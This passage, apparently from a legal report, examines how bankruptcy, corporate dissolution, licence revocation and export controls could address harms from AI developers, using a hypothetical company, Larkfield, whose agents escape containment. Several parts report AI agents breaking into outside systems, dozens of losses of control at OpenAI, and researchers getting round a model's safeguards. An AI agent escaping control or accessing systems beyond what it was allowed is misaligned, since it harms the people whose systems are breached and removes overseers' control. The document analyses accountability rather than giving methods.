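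Lawyers doubted that a court could bind people who were not yet ill, which made the company's shares, the trust's main asset, harder to value. In 1994 Congress added a section to the bankruptcy code to settle the matter for asbestos. It requires a representative for future victims, the approval of 75% of the present claimants who vote, and a trust that can treat present and future claims in much the same way. In return, the judge can also protect certain other parties, such as insurers, from asbestos lawsuits.

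Congress limited the section to asbestos because that was the problem it faced at the time. Many manufacturers faced claims over the same material, and doctors already knew the diseases it caused. Congress also stated that the section did not take away any other power the courts had. Thirty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2024) nonetheless treated the section as evidence that judges cannot protect third parties in the same way in other kinds of bankruptcy. A court could still approve a trust for the victims of an AI disaster, but it would lack the extra powers that the section provides in asbestos cases.

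### Moving the lawsuits into a new company

Some solvent companies have tried to use Chapter 11 without putting their main business into it. In the "Texas two-step", a company uses a Texas law to split into two companies. One gets the business and the other gets the lawsuits, usually with a promise of money to pay the claims. The company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, and the automatic stay halts the suits.

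Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building products, was the first to try this, in 2017, with a subsidiary called Bestwall. Bestwall was still in bankruptcy more than eight years later "with no resolution in sight", according to Bloomberg Law's *'Two-Step' Spat Returns as Claimants, Senators Appeal to Justices* (2026).

Appeals courts disagree about the manoeuvre. Johnson & Johnson moved claims over its talcum powder into a company called LTL Management and promised it enough money to pay them. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia threw out LTL's bankruptcy, holding that LTL had not filed in good faith because it was not in financial distress, as JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Denial of Stay Relief in Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* recounts. Two further attempts also failed.

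The appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, has been more lenient. In February 2026 it held that a solvent company's bankruptcy filing after a two-step is not automatically in bad faith, and it left the stay on asbestos claims in place. One judge dissented at length, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026). On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit 'Two-Step' Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the US Supreme Court had declined to hear the Bestwall case, which could have settled the dispute.

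The two-step would be of little use to Larkfield, which is already insolvent, but it might appeal to a developer that belongs to a much richer group. However, one of Bestwall's main arguments, as HSF Kramer (2026) summarise it, is that Congress specifically allowed companies to channel asbestos claims through bankruptcy. An AI developer could not make that argument. Creditors can also ask a court to reverse a transfer that left too little to pay them.

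### What Purdue's owners could not buy

The owners of a bankrupt company are sometimes richer than the company. The Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the addictive painkiller OxyContin. After a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding the drug, the family took about $11 billion out of the business, which cut its assets by 75%. Purdue filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in 2019.

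The Sacklers offered to return $4.325 billion over a decade in exchange for a court order ending all present and future opioid lawsuits against them. The order would have covered claims for fraud and deliberate wrongdoing, and bound victims who had never agreed to it. Most of the creditors who voted supported the plan, but fewer than 20% of those eligible voted.

The Supreme Court rejected the plan 5–4 in June 2024. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that bankruptcy frees a debtor from its debts in return for nearly everything it owns, and that the Sacklers had neither filed for bankruptcy nor offered anything close to that much. The bankruptcy code lets a plan include "any other appropriate provision", but that phrase follows a list of powers over the debtor's own affairs, so Gorsuch concluded that it doesn't let a judge cancel one non-debtor's claims against another.

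The ruling does not affect releases that claimants agree to. It also does not stop a company from settling its own claims, such as a demand that its owners return money they took out.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in his dissent that the victims might never recover anything unless the Sacklers were released from lawsuits. Purdue had promised to cover some of the family's legal costs and damages, so lawsuits against them could have used up the money meant for all claimants (Congressional Research Service, *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, 2024).

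In the end, the Sacklers agreed to pay more. Judge Sean Lane approved a new plan in November 2025 because it let each claimant choose whether to release the family from liability, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (November 2025)* (2025). The settlement is worth at least $7.4 billion, including at least $6.5 billion from the family, according to WTOP News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* (2026).

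| | First plan | Plan in force since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sacklers pay** | $4.3 billion, later raised to between $5.5 billion and $6 billion | At least $6.5 billion |
| **Lawsuits against the Sacklers** | Barred for everyone | Barred for those who agree |
| **Proof from individual victims** | A sworn statement was enough for the lowest payment | Prescription or similar records |
| **Payment to each eligible victim** | $3,500 to $48,000 | About $8,000 or $16,000 |

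Most of the money goes to state and local governments. About $865 million is for individuals, many of whom will get nothing. Reuters' *After waiting years for justice, many Purdue opioid victims are defeated* found that almost 140,000 people had filed claims by 2021, but the fund's administrator did not ask them until May 2025 for proof that they had used Purdue's pills. By then many doctors and pharmacies had destroyed their records. About 63,000 people sent evidence, and in April 2026 Lane agreed to strike out most of the remaining claims, according to Salon's *After years of waiting, many opioid victims will be shut out* (2026).

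Edward Neiger, a lawyer who helped represent about 30,000 victims, told Reuters that the alternative was to "blow up the settlement". Suing would have been even harder, because nobody who became addicted has ever won a case over it against Purdue or the Sacklers.

The Justice Department is collecting only $225 million of the $5.5 billion in criminal penalties that Purdue Pharma agreed to, so that the rest can go to creditors, according to Reuters' *Purdue Pharma to be sentenced, paving way for opioid settlement* (2026). Collecting the full sum could have left less money for the people Purdue harmed.

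Purdue closed on 1 May 2026. A new company, Knoa Pharma, took over its operations and still makes opioids, but it belongs to a non-profit foundation and may not advertise them, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*. Collecting from the Sacklers has been difficult. In October Lane ruled that members of the family had broken the settlement's terms, as Geoghegan (2026) reported in *Judge Backs Purdue Trusts, Orders Sackler Filings Withdrawn*. Lane later refused to halt the sale of a Connecticut mansion that the family had pledged to the settlement, according to Realtid's *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*.

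### Investors, directors and cloud partners

Larkfield's investors would not have to cover the shortfall, because they have limited liability, but the estate could try to recover money they took out while the company was heading for insolvency. It might recover little, because AI start-ups have mostly raised money from investors rather than paid it to them.

An investor may also be a creditor. Amazon, for example, owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power. If Anthropic became insolvent, Amazon would be paid last for its shares, but any bills Anthropic owed it would rank equally with the victims' claims, and any secured loan it had made would rank ahead of them.

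Victims can still sue directors over their own conduct. If OpenAI filed for Chapter 11, the automatic stay would not normally cover the Tumbler Ridge families' claims against Sam Altman, though a judge could temporarily pause them. A reorganization plan could end those claims only for families who agreed. Companies often promise to cover their directors' legal bills and damages, and Justice Kavanaugh argued in a U.S. Supreme Court dissent that lawsuits against directors could therefore use up the bankrupt company's assets for the benefit of a few claimants.

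A cloud company could face claims like Megan Garcia's against Google. At Lac-Mégantic, oil companies and other businesses paid into the victims' fund because doing so ended every lawsuit against them over the derailment. After *Purdue*, an American judge could not end claims against a cloud company without the claimants' consent. The company would have to settle with those who agreed and keep money back for the rest, so it might pay less into a victims' fund.

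Outsiders still settle. For example, the consulting firm McKinsey agreed to pay $125 million over its work on Purdue's opioid marketing (Wittenberg, 2026, *Purdue's $125M McKinsey Deal Gets OK Ahead Of Ch. 11 Exit*). The Supreme Court left open what counts as agreement, for instance whether a victim who ignores a form has consented. Bankruptcy judges were still struggling with the ruling in September 2026, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*.

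### Victims abroad and injuries that appear later

An escaped agent could do its worst damage in a country where Larkfield has no office. Foreign victims can file claims in an American bankruptcy and generally rank equally with Americans. But they may not learn of the filing deadline in time, and their claims may be worth less if their own country's law provides less compensation for a death.

The American stay is supposed to protect Larkfield's property everywhere, but a foreign court that did not recognise it could let local victims seize a data centre in that country at everyone else's expense. Foreign claimants may also prefer to sue the owners directly. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Canadian municipalities and tribes opposed Purdue's first plan for that reason.

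Some survivors of the station attack might develop lung disease years after breathing the gas. The victims' trust has to hold money back for them, which means paying less to people who are already ill. Suppose the trust receives $18.2 billion, faces $200 billion in known claims and expects another $100 billion in claims later. To treat everyone alike, it has to pay about 6 cents on the dollar. If it pays 9 cents now, almost nothing will be left for the later victims.

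Unlike the survivors of a gas attack, the people whom a stolen copy of Lark-3 might harm in five years cannot be identified now. Courts faced a similar problem when Piper Aircraft went bankrupt in 1991, because some planes it had already sold were bound to crash in later years. A representative claimed $100 million for the future victims, but in 1995 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because those victims had no connection with Piper before its bankruptcy plan took effect. By that reasoning, the later victims of Lark-3 would get no share of Larkfield's estate. Their claims would survive the bankruptcy, but Larkfield might no longer exist by the time they could sue.

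## Can a court dissolve the company?

A state that grants a charter can also cancel it, a step American lawyers often call the "corporate death penalty". Courts have used this power against monopolies, fraudulent companies and businesses that made their money from crime. No American court appears to have dissolved a large company because of an accident.

### The sugar trust

In 1887 the owners of the North River Sugar Refining Company in New York joined more than a dozen other refiners in a trust. They exchanged their shares for trust certificates, and a board of eleven men took control of all the refineries and pooled the profits. The board then had North River stop refining sugar, which reduced the supply. New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the company.

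New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dissolution in *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.* in June 1890. The court said the state had to prove that the company had seriously abused its powers and that the abuse harmed or threatened the public. Technical breaches and wrongs that affected only private parties were not enough. North River lost because it had given up its independence to a board that the state did not supervise and that could dominate a whole industry.

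The judgment did not break up the trust. In 1891 its leaders moved the refineries into American Sugar Refining, a new company in New Jersey, where the law suited them better. The company soon controlled nearly all sugar refining in the United States.

### Who can ask for dissolution today

Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, to revoke a company's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. The 2016 version of the statute, *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*, also let the attorney general act at the request of "a proper party", but the current version omits that phrase. Disaster victims can urge the attorney general to sue but cannot start the case themselves.

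Delaware also has a rule for companies that ignore a writ of mandamus, a court order to perform a legal duty. If a company disobeys the writ for 30 days, the other party can report it to the attorney general, who then has a duty to act, according to the Delaware Code's *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023).

New York's statute is more specific. It lets the attorney general seek dissolution if a company obtained its charter by fraud, exceeded its legal authority, did business in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner", or abused its powers contrary to public policy.

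Neither state sets a number of deaths or offences that would justify dissolution. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a text for law students, describes revocation as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. It also repeats a Delaware judge's remark, made about Massey Energy, that the state does not charter lawbreakers. An explosion at Massey's coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in 2010. Delaware did not revoke the company's charter, and a competitor bought it in 2011.

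### Modern attempts

In September 1998 about thirty campaign groups and individuals petitioned California's attorney general, Dan Lungren, to dissolve the Union Oil Company of California (Unocal). They accused it of repeated pollution, including a huge 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara, and of complicity in forced labour on a gas pipeline in Burma. Lungren's office rejected the petition within days. The petitioners could not bring the case without him, so no judge considered the evidence.

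New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued in August 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group chartered in New York in 1871. Her complaint accused its leaders of spending millions of dollars on themselves and their associates. The NRA filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Texas and said it would move its charter there, but a judge dismissed the filing because its real purpose was to escape the New York case.

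In March 2022 a New York judge, Joel Cohen, refused to consider dissolving the NRA. He said the law required harm to the public, and the alleged wrongs had mainly hurt the association, its members and its donors. He also thought the state's attorney general, Letitia James, could correct the problems by less drastic means without silencing millions of members. The rest of the case continued, and in 2024 a jury ordered the NRA's former leader, Wayne LaPierre, to repay about $4.4 million.

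A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be the kind of public harm that James could not show. But she alleged years of deliberate misconduct, and an attorney general suing over one escaped agent might have no similar pattern to cite.

In November 2018, a Delaware judge cancelled the legal existence of the companies behind Backpage, a classified advertising website. According to Open Casebook, the site had repeatedly advertised prostitution and the exploitation of children. The companies were limited liability companies, which can lose their legal status in much the same way as corporations. The cancellation had little practical effect because federal agents had already seized the website in April and the business had pleaded guilty to human trafficking.

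A judge may also withdraw such an order. In September 2023 Arthur Engoron, a New York judge, ordered the cancellation of several of Donald Trump's business certificates after finding that Trump had persistently overstated his wealth. Five months later Engoron withdrew the order because he had decided to have outsiders supervise the companies instead.

### Britain, France and federal sentencing

In Britain, a government minister can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest, usually after officials have inspected its records. The judge must decide that winding it up is "just and equitable", but nobody has to prove a crime. The Insolvency Service, the agency that handles these petitions, mostly uses them against companies running scams, such as selling worthless investments.

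The British test is broad enough to cover a reckless AI developer. English courts can also wind up a foreign company that has a sufficient connection with England, but its most important assets may be abroad. If a judge wound up DeepMind Technologies, the English company behind Google's AI laboratory in London, Google could keep running any models it held in American data centres.

French criminal courts can sentence a company to dissolution, but only if its founders created it to commit the crime or its managers diverted it from its proper purpose to do so. In the second case, the crime must also carry at least three years in prison for an individual. Dissolution is not a penalty for involuntary manslaughter, so a court could not dissolve Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer, over a fatal accident.

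In 2009, French prosecutors asked a Paris court to dissolve two Church of Scientology organisations for fraud. A few weeks earlier, a law meant to simplify the legal code had removed dissolution as a penalty for fraud, apparently by mistake, so the court could not order it. The court fined the organisations €600,000, and parliament later restored dissolution as a penalty.

American federal judges cannot cancel a company's state charter as part of a criminal sentence. But if the company operated primarily for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, federal sentencing guidelines call for a fine equal to all its net assets, meaning whatever remains after it has paid innocent creditors. The fine cannot exceed the maximum for the offence, and judges do not have to follow the guidelines.

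| | Who asks | What the court must find | What the owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delaware revocation** | Attorney general | Abuse, misuse or nonuse of corporate powers | Whatever remains after creditors |
| **New York dissolution** | Attorney general | Persistent fraud or illegality, abuse of powers, or another listed ground | Whatever remains after creditors |
| **British winding up** | Government minister | Winding up is just and equitable | Whatever remains after creditors |
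| **French dissolution** | Prosecutor | The company was a vehicle for the crime | Whatever remains after fines and creditors |
| **US fine for criminal businesses** | Federal prosecutor | A primarily criminal purpose or method | Nothing, unless the legal maximum is lower than net assets |

Larkfield AI would probably not face the French or federal penalties, because it sells a useful model to millions of people and neither the station attack nor the water attack was the purpose of its business. The British test and the two state statutes give judges more discretion, though American judges have used it cautiously.

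### Does a conviction kill a company?

Prosecutors have sometimes held back from charging large companies for fear that a conviction would destroy them. The usual example of this danger is Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts, and Andersen's staff had destroyed many Enron documents.

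In March 2002, prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice, and a jury convicted it in June. The fine was only $500,000, but federal rules barred convicted firms from auditing companies with publicly traded shares, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, many of whom moved to rival firms and took clients with them.

In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction, because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong. By then Andersen had almost no business left. The Enron scandal had already damaged the reputation an auditor depends on, and clients had started to leave before the trial, so the verdict alone does not explain the collapse.

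Gabriel Markoff tested whether other companies met the same fate in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013). He used law professor Brandon Garrett's database of corporate convictions to trace what happened to the publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Of just over fifty companies, most were still in business, some had merged with others, and a few had failed. He found none that had failed because of a conviction.

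Markoff concluded that prosecutors should convict more companies and offer fewer deals that let them avoid a conviction. His results support that advice only in part, because prosecutors chose which companies to convict. If they offered deals to the companies most likely to collapse, the convicted ones would be less likely to collapse than companies in general. The sample also leaves out private firms and partnerships such as Andersen.

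Large corporate groups can also limit the consequences of a conviction by having a subsidiary plead guilty. When the drug maker Pfizer settled a case over illegal marketing of the painkiller Bextra in 2009, a subsidiary pleaded guilty. Pfizer could therefore keep selling medicines to the US government's health programmes, which exclude companies convicted of such offences.

PG&E survived after pleading guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter, which fits Markoff's findings. A conviction is most dangerous to a company that legally needs a clean record to do its main business, as auditors did. American law doesn't require a clean record to train or sell an AI model. A convicted developer could lose federal contracts, because agencies may refuse to deal with offenders, and nervous customers might leave. But it could keep selling to customers who still wanted the model.

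### What Delaware and California could do to OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Delaware's attorney general could ask the Court of Chancery to revoke either company's charter. The public purpose gives victims no extra rights, because only shareholders with a substantial stake (normally 2% of the shares) can sue directors for neglecting it.

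At OpenAI, a Delaware charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, although the charity owned only 26% of the shares in early 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. Both organizations have their headquarters in California.

This structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to reorganise its business. The consumer group Public Citizen had wanted the charity dissolved, arguing that it had abandoned its mission long ago. The attorneys general negotiated conditions instead. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a say because she represents the people a Delaware charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's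 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI promised that state:

- The charity's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security matters, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only its mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
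- The charity must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter.
- A state court in San Francisco will settle disputes about the agreement.

These promises may be more useful to a state than the power to revoke a charter. If OpenAI's managers released a model that the safety committee had blocked, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the agreement without having to show that OpenAI had abused its corporate powers. But the agreement does not let Bonta block a model that the committee has approved, and it contains no provision on dissolution.

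Much therefore depends on the committee's independence. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), produced by campaigners, objects that nine of the charity's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is one of the two who don't.

Dissolving only the charity could make matters worse. OpenAI Group would keep its models, but the safety committee would disappear with the charity unless the court arranged for another body to take over its powers.

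Jennings is now investigating OpenAI. Her department has served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. As of 4 December 2026, Jennings does not appear to have asked a court to revoke OpenAI's charter.

California cannot cancel a Delaware charter, and its dissolution statute covers only companies it chartered. It can still sue companies chartered elsewhere over their conduct, as Bonta did in November when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. He blames the intrusion on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

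Other states have less leverage. Florida has asked a judge to halt OpenAI's new models under a statute that provides for orders effective "throughout the state". Such an order is unlikely to apply anywhere else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. A judge in California can more easily enforce an order against OpenAI because the company's managers work there.

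OpenAI might dispute the extent of California's authority over a Delaware company. When critics of its reorganisation urged Bonta to intervene, OpenAI (2025) wrote to him that the points in dispute included the scope of his office's authority and whether California or Delaware law applied. OpenAI accepted the San Francisco court's authority over disputes about its promises when it signed the October agreement. Anthropic has never been a charity and appears to have no comparable agreement with either state, so an attorney general would have to rely on general law.

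### Teachout's case for dissolving repeat offenders

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, wants states to take dissolution seriously. In an interview with the AI critic Gary Marcus, *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?* (2026), she called it the "most powerful tool" against companies that repeatedly break the law.

Teachout, who once investigated companies for New York's attorney general, argues that existing law can deal with AI developers. She points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, got into Australian government health systems, and tried to enter a US Department of Education website and a university library. She also mentions suicides and killings in which ChatGPT may have played a part.

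OpenAI says nobody intended the break-ins. Teachout thinks prosecutors should test that claim by demanding internal documents, especially because whistleblowers have made allegations about what the company knew. She says officials should investigate the offences she discusses, not that OpenAI is guilty of all of them.

One objection is that a company can cause an accident through carelessness, and owe its victims billions, without abusing the powers the state gave it in its charter. Courts have also usually wanted a pattern of serious wrongdoing before they dissolve a company. If any fatal accident were enough, railways, hospitals and chemical firms could lose their charters.

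That reply is convincing for a first accident but weaker for a tenth. If the water attack is the first time one of Larkfield's agents has escaped, and Larkfield had followed the best available containment methods, its charter should be safe. But suppose nine agents had escaped before, engineers had asked for the tests to stop, and the directors had continued them to release Lark-4 on time. An attorney general could then argue that Larkfield was using its corporate powers to run a business that it knew endangered the public.

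OpenAI falls between these two examples. Most of the at least 80 losses of control that Bonta's office counts may have harmed nobody, and no court has yet found that any of them broke the law. A court needs a record of violations to dissolve a company for *repeat lawbreaking*, and prosecutors and attorneys general have not yet established one.

A state could build that record in stages. It could first obtain an order requiring specific safeguards, then fine the company if it disobeyed, and seek dissolution only if it kept disobeying. Each step would give the managers a chance to comply, and if they didn't, a later judge would have firmer evidence of abuse. But this process could take years, and it would not help if the first serious violation caused a catastrophe.

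Braman, Gabaldon and Cho (2025), in *Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability*, propose rewriting a criminal company's charter instead of cancelling it. After a conviction, or a deal to avoid one, a state would require the company to do all its business there through a public benefit corporation, on terms the state sets. OpenAI and Anthropic already have that legal form, so any improvement would have to come from the terms. OpenAI's October 2025 promises are an example of what a state can get without a conviction.

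### What happens to the model

Under Delaware law, Larkfield would continue to exist for at least three years after dissolution so that it could sell its property, pay its debts and defend lawsuits, but it could not carry on its old business. Any case begun in that time would continue to the end. If a court had revoked the charter, the court could appoint a receiver to wind up the company in place of its managers.

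The company must also set money aside for claims that nobody has made yet if they are likely to arise within ten years. That could help the later victims of Lark-3, who would have no share in a bankruptcy under the reasoning in the Piper Aircraft case. If the money runs short, creditors are paid in order of priority, much as in bankruptcy.

Anything left after creditors are paid goes to the shareholders. Suppose Larkfield's assets sell for $60 billion, it owes $25 billion to victims and other creditors, and the court sets aside $5 billion for later claims. The shareholders receive the remaining $30 billion. They may have lost a business that was worth much more as a going concern, but the dissolution takes nothing else from them. If later victims' claims exceed the $5 billion, no shareholder can be made to pay back more than he or she received.

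Lark-3 is probably Larkfield's most valuable asset, so the receiver would normally try to sell it for as much as possible. A buyer with its own computers could start running the model as soon as the sale closed. If no buyer appeared, the receiver could give the model's weights to the shareholders along with the other remaining property.

The Delaware statute lets the judge make "just and equitable" orders about a dissolved company's assets. An attorney general could argue that these include an order to destroy a dangerous model. But the statute does not mention destruction, and creditors would object to losing the asset that was supposed to be sold to pay them. Unless the judge ordered the model destroyed, or another court or regulator prohibited its use, Lark-3 could remain in use after the company that built it was dissolved.

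## Is there a licence to revoke?

An agency that controls permission to operate can often stop a dangerous activity the same day, whereas a court could take years to dissolve a company. But an agency can withdraw permission only for activities that require it, and American law requires none for most of what a frontier developer does.

### How an agency takes a licence away

A licensing statute normally lists the grounds for revocation, such as danger to the public, a false statement to the regulator or a lapse in insurance. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to notify the licence holder of its alleged violations in writing and give it a chance to comply before starting proceedings. A company that disputes the charge usually gets a hearing inside the agency and can then appeal to a court.

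The agency may skip the warning if the violation was wilful or if public safety requires faster action. It can then suspend the licence before holding a hearing. The Supreme Court accepted suspension before a hearing in 1979, in the case of a harness-racing trainer whose licence New York had suspended for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. But the Court also held that the state owed him a prompt hearing once the suspension began, which New York's law had not guaranteed.

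Revocation ends the permission, so the company has to apply again from the beginning. After a suspension it usually only has to show that it has fixed the problem, as the Lac-Mégantic railway did within days by producing new evidence of insurance.

Bank regulators can also arrange for another institution to take over from a bank they close. On 25 September 2026 California closed Nano Banc, a bank in Irvine, and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as receiver. A Utah bank agreed to take on nearly all of Nano Banc's deposits, according to a news item alongside the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). No American agency has a similar procedure for maintaining service to an AI developer's customers if the developer is closed.

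### Cruise

The driverless taxi company Cruise, which General Motors controlled, is the best recent example of a technology company losing its permits. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

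Cruise needed several permits to operate in California. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended, with immediate effect, its permits to test driverless cars and to offer them to the public. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars.

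The Department of Motor Vehicles gave two main reasons: the cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information by showing officials a video that stopped before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the picture. It also found that nobody had told the officials about the dragging.

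The suspension had no end date. The department told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement, but Cruise never got its Californian driverless permits back. Two days after losing them, it also stopped driverless operations in other states, where California had no authority. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff the next month.

General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. The company cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. The suspension had made both problems worse, but a company with a profitable product might have survived it.

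General Motors kept the technology, bought out the other shareholders, and combined Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance for private cars. About half of Cruise's remaining employees lost their jobs in February 2025. That October, General Motors announced a system for 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road, and said the system drew on Cruise's software.

The suspension worked quickly because Cruise's cars were on California's streets, where the police could see them. It also left the company free to keep developing the same software under supervision. If an agency suspended Lark-3, Larkfield could keep running it on its own servers without outsiders noticing, unless the order covered internal use and inspectors could check for it.

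### What an AI developer needs permission for

The United States has no general licence for training or releasing an AI model. A developer may need a building permit for a data centre or an air-quality permit for the generators that power it. A company that puts a model into a car, a medical device or an aircraft may need approval for that product. Withdrawing one of these permits could disrupt a developer's business, but an official who revoked an air-quality permit because of a cyberattack would probably lose in court.

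President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. However, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggest in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

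According to Jonathan Tam's *United States*, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't require permission either, though Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. A developer that breaks these laws may have to pay a penalty, but there is no licence to revoke.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union doesn't license AI developers, but it can order a model off its market. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model reaches a certain level of capability, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, must notify the European Commission. It does not have to wait for approval. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models in four steps:

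1. It can demand documents and information from the developer (Article 91).
2. If the documents are not enough, or a panel of scientists has raised an alert about a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so (Article 92).
3. It can tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

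Before the third step, the Commission may hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of one of the most capable models offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

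Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" a withdrawal, but a developer that ignores the request risks the fine. For a company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be about $1.1 billion, or roughly 11 days' revenue. That might not persuade it to withdraw a very profitable model, though refusing would also harm its position with other European regulators and customers.

The Commission could use these powers after the station attack if Larkfield sold Lark-3 in Europe. Using them after the water attack would be harder, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. Even a complete withdrawal would apply only to the EU, so Larkfield could keep selling Lark-3 to Americans from the same servers.

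### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service by placing export controls on them, using powers that Congress had written for another purpose. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model could find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

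Export controls normally stop goods and know-how from reaching other countries. But American rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The June order followed the same logic. According to Mondaq, it required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, wherever they were, including the company's foreign employees.

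Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone on 12 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Customers had little hope of compensation because Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability for lost profits.

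The department's authority over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice rules and ordinary court review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but it cannot simply ask a judge to decide whether the evidence justified the order. Anthropic therefore had less protection than the racehorse trainer, even though the order stopped a service with customers around the world.

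The legal basis also made the order a poor fit for the danger. An American criminal could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have let Americans keep using the model with the same faulty safeguards, while locking out foreign engineers who might have helped repair them.

British law has a similar gap. Its export controls could stop a developer from supplying a model abroad, but not from using it in Britain. Mondaq reports that an MP has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down an AI system or the data centre running it. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone had compromised the technology and that it was likely to endanger lives or disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale.

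### Four proposals for a power to suspend

Some members of Congress want a power designed for AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating their own bill, and Anthropic has circulated a draft.

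The terms of the FRONTIER Act below come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The terms of the kill switch bill come from Roll Call and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) relayed Reuters' reporting on the senators' talks. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described Anthropic's draft.

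| | FRONTIER Act, July version | AI Kill Switch Act | Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Anthropic's draft |
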